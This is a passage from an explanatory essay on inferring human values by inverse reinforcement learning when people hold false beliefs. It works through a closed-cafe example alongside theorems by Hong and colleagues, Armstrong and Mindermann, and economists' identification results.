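where θ̂ is the learner's estimate and θ* is the truth. The divergence limits how badly the true value can fit the record under the learner's assumption, and the curvature m ensures that values far from the best fit do much worse than that. The true value therefore has to be close to the estimate.

For false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues also show that

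divergence ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the size of the largest possible reward. Δ measures how far the person's internal model is from the learner's. Each action has a total difference between the two models' probabilities for the next states, and Δ is the largest of these totals. The limit is proportional to Δ, so the error it bounds is guaranteed to vanish as the assumed beliefs approach the real ones. But the limit is too loose to estimate the harm from a realistic mistake. In the paper's grid experiments, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, it comes to 75,000 × Δ.

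The cafe example shows what the conditions exclude. For the person with p = 0.9 and c = 3, a learner that knows that w = −1 will estimate c at 2.7/q, where q is the probability that it attributes to them:

| Probability attributed, q | Inferred value of a drink |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.89 | 3.03 |
| 0.8 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 270 |
| 0 | No value fits |

When q is high, a small error about the belief leads to a small error about the value, as Hong and colleagues' theorem implies. As q falls, the estimated value grows very large. The value of the drink affects the learner's predictions only through qc, so the curvature m falls roughly with the square of q. At q = 0, the case of the closed cafe, m is zero and the theorem no longer applies. If the learner also has to infer w, the theorem does not apply at any q, because many pairs of c and w fit the record equally well.

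Skalse and Abate similarly argue that data rarely single out one reward function in real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. They also criticize the squared difference in θ as a measure of error, because two reward functions can have very different values of θ and rank every policy identically, or have almost the same values and rank them in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues recognize these limitations and regard whether the data single out one reward function as a separate question from theirs. The cafe example suggests that the two questions are closely connected when beliefs are false.

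### Experiments with simulated and real mistakes

Hong and colleagues tested their result on three small grids with a goal, deadly lava and a nearer stopping point worth 1. The learner had to infer the goal's value from the moves of simulated people. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, but the people thought this happened less often, so they headed for the goal by routes that were more dangerous than they realized. The learner assumed they knew the true rate. Its error about the goal's value grew as the people's beliefs became less accurate, without a sudden jump.

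Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of Lunar Lander where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters would push the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly. The researchers then collected landings from 10 people and trained a single policy to imitate them all. These people tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner started with a model of a near-optimal pilot, and it located the pad more accurately as the researchers mixed in more of the policy that imitated the real players.

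This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had only one unknown number to infer, so it could not confuse two values as it does c and w. Its model also improved by moving directly towards the policy that produced the data. A researcher trying to improve a model of human beliefs does not know that direction, and may correct one error while introducing another.

### What a known mistake can reveal

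A learner that knows about a person's mistake may learn more from that person than from someone who makes none. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, because there is no independent record of a real person's true reward function to check the inferred one against. Two of the biases affect what people believe about the results of their actions. *Optimism* makes good results seem more likely than they are. To model the *illusion of control*, Chan and colleagues raise each transition probability to a power n and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The person thinks the world is more predictable than it is if n is above 1, and less predictable if n is below 1.

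One study used exact Bayesian inference in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. When the learner knew the person's bias exactly, it could infer rewards more accurately from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This held at some strength of every kind of bias tested except a bias in how people weigh gains and losses. With the longest records, of 30 steps, the learner learned most from strong optimists, followed by people who thought the world was much more random than it was (n = 0.1).

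Mistaken people can be more informative because their behaviour sometimes varies more with what they want. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a walker on slippery ice stands near a hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational walker backs away from the hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimist risks heading for the larger one, which shows which it is. Similarly, a trip to the closed cafe shows how much someone likes its drinks only if they expect it to be open.

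When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as noisily optimal, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its prior, so ignoring the evidence would have been better. The same thing happens in the closed cafe example. If the learner assumes the person knows the cafe is closed, then after 17 trips in 20 evenings it infers with near certainty that they enjoy the walk.

Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisily optimal choice. Skalse and Abate (2024) cite the study in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as empirical confirmation that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors and that improving the model can reduce them. Their theorems show that such improvement can't be guaranteed for every possible reward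 function, but they don't rule it out in typical cases.

### Bounds from 2026

More recent theorems also give guarantees that depend on how wrong the learner's assumption is. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its results to experts who do not behave exactly as the learner assumes. The learner's conclusions then carry an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. The paper's example is an expert whose noise level the learner has wrong. It does not test false beliefs, which can repeatedly lead a person to do much worse than optimal.

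Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that cannot see the true state and estimates it with an imperfect model. They divide the error in the inferred rewards into three parts. One shrinks as people make more comparisons, one comes from the imperfect model, and one comes from a technical adjustment to the calculation. More comparisons do not remove the error that comes from the model.

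Zolnouri and Cayci's guarantee requires the world to forget its past quickly, so that errors in the estimated state fade instead of building up. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. The condition is

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

For instance, if κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P must be above 0.6. A cafe that may have shut for good fails the condition, because an open cafe stays open and a closed one stays closed, which makes κ_P 0. The theorem is about the learner's beliefs, not those of the person it is studying. But a learner that infers people's beliefs from the evidence they have does the same kind of calculation, so it could face the same build-up of errors.

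### Shared models and fitted models

Skalse and Abate's theorems apply to any transition model that the learner treats as known, including the shared model of standard IRL and an internal model fitted on earlier tasks, as in Reddy and colleagues' two-stage method. In the worst case, a fitted probability of 0.89 is no safer than one from the shared model. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer either approach, and the choice depends on which model is likely to be closer to what the person believes.

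Under the shared-model assumption, learning more about the world makes the learner worse at understanding people who have not learned the same things. The cafe is closed, so in the last table the learner's own model of the world becomes more accurate as q falls towards 0. But the learner attributes the same q to the person, so its estimate of what a drink is worth to them gets steadily worse. This is a serious problem for using IRL in AI systems that know far more than people do. A learner that keeps a separate internal model for the person can find out that the cafe has closed without concluding that the person knows.

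In such a case, a fitted model can be better without being exact. A learner that is given w = −1 and puts the person's confidence at 0.7 instead of 0.9 infers that a drink is worth 3.86, which is too high but close enough to justify having one delivered. The larger danger is attributing a false belief to someone who does not have one, such as the contented walker, for whom the shared model is exactly right. Chan and colleagues found that a rough estimate is often good enough, but their learners were already given the kind of mistake the person was making.

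## Whether behaviour can separate mistaken beliefs from unusual values

Either the learner infers from behaviour what kind of mistakes people make, or the designer has to specify them. Skalse and Abate consider it practically impossible to fully capture the relationship between preferences and behaviour in a simple model, which is a reason to infer as much as possible from the data. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without some assumption about how a person plans, no amount of behaviour rules out any set of values.

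### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is their version of the behavioural model and includes the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they give it complete knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every state. The learner only has to divide that policy into a planner and a reward function.

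Suppose a person can see the cafe's windows from home. They go when the lights are on and stay in when the lights are off. Every pair in this table produces exactly that behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest total reward | A drink is worth 3, the walk −1 and staying at home 0 |
| Chooses the action with the lowest total reward | A drink is worth −3, the walk 1 and staying at home 0 |
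| Ignores the reward function and follows the rule "go if the lights are on" | Everything is worth 0 |
| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going when the lights are on or staying when they are off, otherwise 0 |
| Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going when the lights are on or staying when they are off, otherwise 0 |

The bottom three rows use nothing specific to cafes, and anyone could write equivalents for any policy, though most people would pick the top row. The general theorem takes one line to prove. Any reward function can produce any policy if the planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy.

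An assistant that settled on the second row would work hard to keep drinks away from someone who likes them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. If people planned optimally, watching them in enough different environments would resolve the ordinary ambiguity of IRL and settle what they want. But if they might plan in any way at all, more observation doesn't help, because the bottom three rows can fit whatever they do in each new environment.

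When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pairs in the bottom three rows add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit. The second row adds two minus signs to the top row, so the two pairs are about equally complex. These results hold for any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as finding a maximum.

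They also conjecture that the right pair is more complex than the simplest ones, because it would have to record the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might contain people's real goals and ways of planning. The argument from minus signs does not depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone is not enough to distinguish what a person wants from what they most want to avoid.

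### Coherent people with different beliefs

Nobody seriously thinks that people aim for what they value least, and assuming coherence excludes planners that do. So let the learner consider only people who make noisily optimal choices with β = 1, and let the belief p be the only thing it does not know about how they plan. The person sets out for the closed cafe on 85% of evenings, which fixes

pc + w = 1.7

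and nothing else. For any c other than zero, the belief that makes the values fit is

p = (1.7 − w) / c

This is a possible belief if it lies between 0 and 1, which happens when 1.7 lies between w, the worth of a trip without a drink, and w + c, the worth of a trip with one. Coherence therefore excludes some values. For example, someone with w = −1 and c = 2 would get at most 1 from going, which is less than 1.7. But if c = 3, w can be anything from −1.3 to 1.7, and if the person detests the drink, with c = −10, w can be anything from 1.7 to 11.7.

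The same behaviour can make sense under two opposite reward functions, as a poker example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows. Alice holds a full house, and only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob might hold would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. Either way, she acts sensibly on her beliefs, and because one player's gain is the other's loss, each reward function is the negative of the other.

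Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision, because one procedure uses the cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour. That would work if an observer knew what each part of the procedure represented, but this is hard to establish when the procedure takes place in a human brain.

Other things being equal, a preference for simple explanations favours the principle of charity that assumes the person shares the learner's transition model. The learner already has a model in which the cafe is closed, so attributing it to the person adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation, while a separate false belief takes extra code. Under the shared model, the learner concludes that the person likes the walk.

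### Whether decision theory can settle what someone believes

Lewis and Davidson both hoped that decision theory would let an interpreter infer a person's beliefs from their choices. They relied on a *representation theorem* that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the theorem lets an interpreter derive probabilities and utilities that represent the person's degrees of belief and desire. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that neither this theorem nor its alternatives can do what Lewis and Davidson needed.

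In Jeffrey's theory, preferences fix only the products of probability and utility, such as the term pc in the cafe example. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine an interpreter who knows every choice that a woman called Karla is disposed to make, which is far more than any IRL record contains. They ask whether she thinks it more likely that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, or that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have one. Two sets of probabilities and utilities can fit all her choices and still give opposite answers. The ambiguity disappears if there is no limit to how desirable things could be for her, but they doubt that people's preferences are like that.

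Leonard Savage's theory separates probability from utility. It assumes that people have preferences about acts that lead to the same outcome whatever the state of the world. Having a drink delivered to the door is close to such an act, because the person gets the drink whether or not the cafe is open. If they accept a free delivery 95% of the time, then c = 3, whatever they believe about the cafe. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that many of the acts Savage needs are impossible. For example, no act could have the same outcome whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to cover all of a person's beliefs, but a learner that only has to infer beliefs about one cafe can often find the act it needs.

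Other theories add more information. The decision theorist James Joyce uses a person's judgements about which things are more probable as a separate input, but an interpreter cannot learn these from behaviour alone. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For instance, someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if it is beef. Choices between actual dinners would not reveal that preference. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that the theories undemanding enough to fit ordinary people do not determine what those people believe, and that the theories that do either demand too much of people or assume facts about the mind that the interpreter was trying to discover.

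Under Lewis's principle of charity, the interpreter attributes to Karla the beliefs that her evidence supports. The interpreter must therefore already know what her evidence was and what she thought likely before she had it, so the principle cannot separate mistaken beliefs from unusual values using behaviour alone. The learner that correctly inferred the beliefs of the cafe's 20 regulars also had a record of their eight visits and an assumption about their prior beliefs.

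### Solving the cafe example

People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let a learner infer the rest.

The cafe example has three unknowns, and three kinds of evidence are enough to find them:

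| Evidence | What it gives | What the learner must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| The person sets out on 85% of ordinary evenings | pc + w = 1.7 | They choose coherently |
| A large sign opposite their front door then announces the closure, and they set out on 27% of evenings | w = −1 | They read the sign and believe it, and it does not change what they value |
| Before the sign went up, they put the chance that the cafe was open at 90% | p = 0.9 | They were sincere, meant by "90%" what the learner means, and acted on the belief they reported |

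The value of a drink is then (1.7 + 1)/0.9 = 3, and the learner has all three true values. (Strictly, c is the value of everything the closure takes away, which may include the company.)

The sign distinguishes the mistaken person from the contented walker, who walks on 85% of evenings with or without it. A record of three walks in the first ten evenings after the sign appears is about 1,700 times as likely for a person with w = −1 as for the contented walker. To use this evidence, the learner must allow beliefs to change and assume a modest form of correspondence, that people are right about a large sign in front of them.

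The drop from 85% to 27% is still compatible with the shared-model assumption, because rewards in IRL can depend on the state, which includes the sign. The person may always have known about the closure and valued the walk at 1.7 without the sign and −1 with it. No behaviour can refute this explanation, which is a milder version of the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does in each state. To exclude it, the designer has to assume that information changes what people expect but not what they value. That is usually reasonable, though news of the closure might also make the person value the walk less by making it sad to pass the cafe.

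People's reports of their beliefs need interpreting as much as their walks do. Saying "90%" is an action, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers it too, and Davidson's interpreter would have to work out what the speaker meant by it. People also round numbers and exaggerate. If someone said "90%" when their confidence was 70%, the learner would underestimate the value of a drink by 0.86. Economists have relied increasingly on such reports over the past three decades. *Expectation, Anticipation, and Identification*, a thesis on the decisions of elderly people, explains that surveys that collect them let researchers relax or check assumptions they would otherwise have to make.

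A change in a known reward can replace the report, or test it. Suppose the record includes some weeks, before the sign went up, when the person had heard that drinks cost more, by an amount the learner knows to be worth 2 to them. They would pay only if they got a drink, so going was worth

p(c − 2) + w = 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1

and they set out on 47.5% of evenings. The value of going fell by 1.8 when the price rose by 2, so p = 1.8/2 = 0.9. This resembles measuring a belief by offering a bet. Davidson rejected Frank Ramsey's version of that method because the interpreter would have to describe the bets in a language the person understood. Designers of learning algorithms usually share a language with the people they study, so they can use it.

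The calculation assumes that the person has the same internal model when choosing at both prices. Reddy and colleagues' two-stage method makes a similar assumption when it learns beliefs from tasks with known rewards, and it did much better than inferring beliefs and rewards together. News of a price rise could make the assumption false, because a cafe that is changing its prices is evidently still in business. If the news made the person certain that the cafe was open, they would set out on 50% of evenings, and the learner would estimate p to be 0.85.

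Observing people in several environments helps only if the learner knows their beliefs in each one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which the behaviour of two agents reveals a reward function they share. The agents must differ in their dynamics or their discount rates, and the learner must know the dynamics and discount rate of each agent.

More data can mislead a learner that assumes the person knows the truth. Suppose the person also spends time in a second town, where a similar cafe really does open on nine evenings in ten. They expect a drink with probability 0.9 in both towns, so they set out on 85% of evenings in both. The learner infers w = 1.7 from the closed cafe. From the open one it gets 0.9c + 1.7 = 1.7, so c = 0. The learner could not estimate what a drink was worth to this person from the first town alone, but with data from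 both it concludes with certainty that they have no interest in one.

### What economists have recovered from choices

Economists have used several of these strategies on real decisions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis servers by Anderson and colleagues, who could treat the reward as known (1 for winning a game, 0 for losing it). With some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, they inferred how servers believed the direction of each serve affected their chances. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why the servers played less than optimally.

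An, Hu and Xiao (2021), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, drop the assumption of rational expectations and prove that choices over time can still identify both beliefs and preferences. They illustrate the method with American survey data on women's employment. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the restrictions their proofs depend on, including that payoffs and transition probabilities must stay the same over time if the decisions have a last date.

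A last date would help researchers separate beliefs from values. An employee in their final year at work has no later years to consider, so their choices reflect only what each option is worth to them in itself. Once researchers know those values, they can use choices from earlier years to work out what the employee expected to happen.

If the decision problem has no last date, An and colleagues have to assume that people have rational expectations about one of the variables describing their situation. This assumes a small amount of correspondence between people's beliefs and the world. Researchers can then use people's correct beliefs about that variable to measure their errors about the others.

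Firms also act on beliefs about their rivals. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, show how to test whether those beliefs are correct. The test needs a variable that affects a firm's decisions only through what the firm expects its rivals to do. Recovering the beliefs and payoffs also requires reliable estimates of the firm's beliefs at two values of that variable, so some knowledge of beliefs has to come from elsewhere. In data on fast-food restaurants, Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs. An analysis that assumed unbiased beliefs substantially underestimated how much competition mattered.

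A recent result shows how quickly the need for charity can return. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, study people who are unsure what their options are worth and who pay for information before they choose. Let v_j be the real payoff of option j and λ the cost of information. Let g_j be the probability of choosing j, averaged over the payoffs the person thinks possible beforehand. Then

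P(j) = g_j exp(v_j/λ) / Σ g_k exp(v_k/λ)

The sum runs over all the options k. Prior beliefs affect choices through g, and real payoffs affect them through v. If people differ only in ways the researcher observes, then with enough variation between them the researcher can identify even their prior beliefs, whether right or wrong. If they also differ in ways the researcher does not observe, as real people nearly always do, the researcher must assume that the prior is not too far from the truth in order to identify it. This assumption is a weak form of truth-maximizing charity.

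These results all assume that people choose well given what they believe, so none of them contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Rawat and Rust observe that there is still relatively little work on distinguishing irrational beliefs from an inability to optimize. The Lunar Lander players illustrate this problem, because they may have misjudged gravity or reacted too slowly.

### A working rule or part of what belief is

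As a working rule, charity is a presumption that the learner holds until evidence comes in. The learner can therefore test the shared-model assumption against behaviour. The assumption implies that the sign will make no difference, because the person would already know about the closure, but in the example the sign makes a large difference. A learner that gives other internal models some probability, and expects values to stay the same, will abandon the assumption after a few evenings, while one that gives those models no probability will have to infer that the person dislikes signs.

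Lewis and Davidson wanted more from charity than this. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain, Davidson thought that everyday interpretation gives rise to principles that are part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. Lewis thought that everyday psychology defines these states by the roles they play. If they are right about coherence, no experiment could find a person whose beliefs and desires had nothing to do with their choices. This is a good reason to dismiss the planner whose choices don't depend on its reward function, since a value that makes no difference to anything a person would do is hardly a value.

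But this does not determine p. On either philosopher's view, someone who is 90% sure that a closed cafe is open has acceptable beliefs, and so does someone who knows it is closed. Coherence may be part of what belief is, but whether a person has heard that the cafe closed is an ordinary question of fact.

Davidson saw no problem when several interpretations fit equally well. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume instead that there is a fact about what Karla believes, even if her choices do not reveal it. Davidson's comparison does not suit the cafe example, because people who make the same trips can want different things. With w = −1, a person with p = 0.9 and c = 3 makes the same trips as a person with p = 0.5 and c = 5.4, both before and after the sign goes up. But if an assistant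 offered to deliver a drink at a cost worth 4 to each of them, the first would accept 27% of the time and the second 80%.
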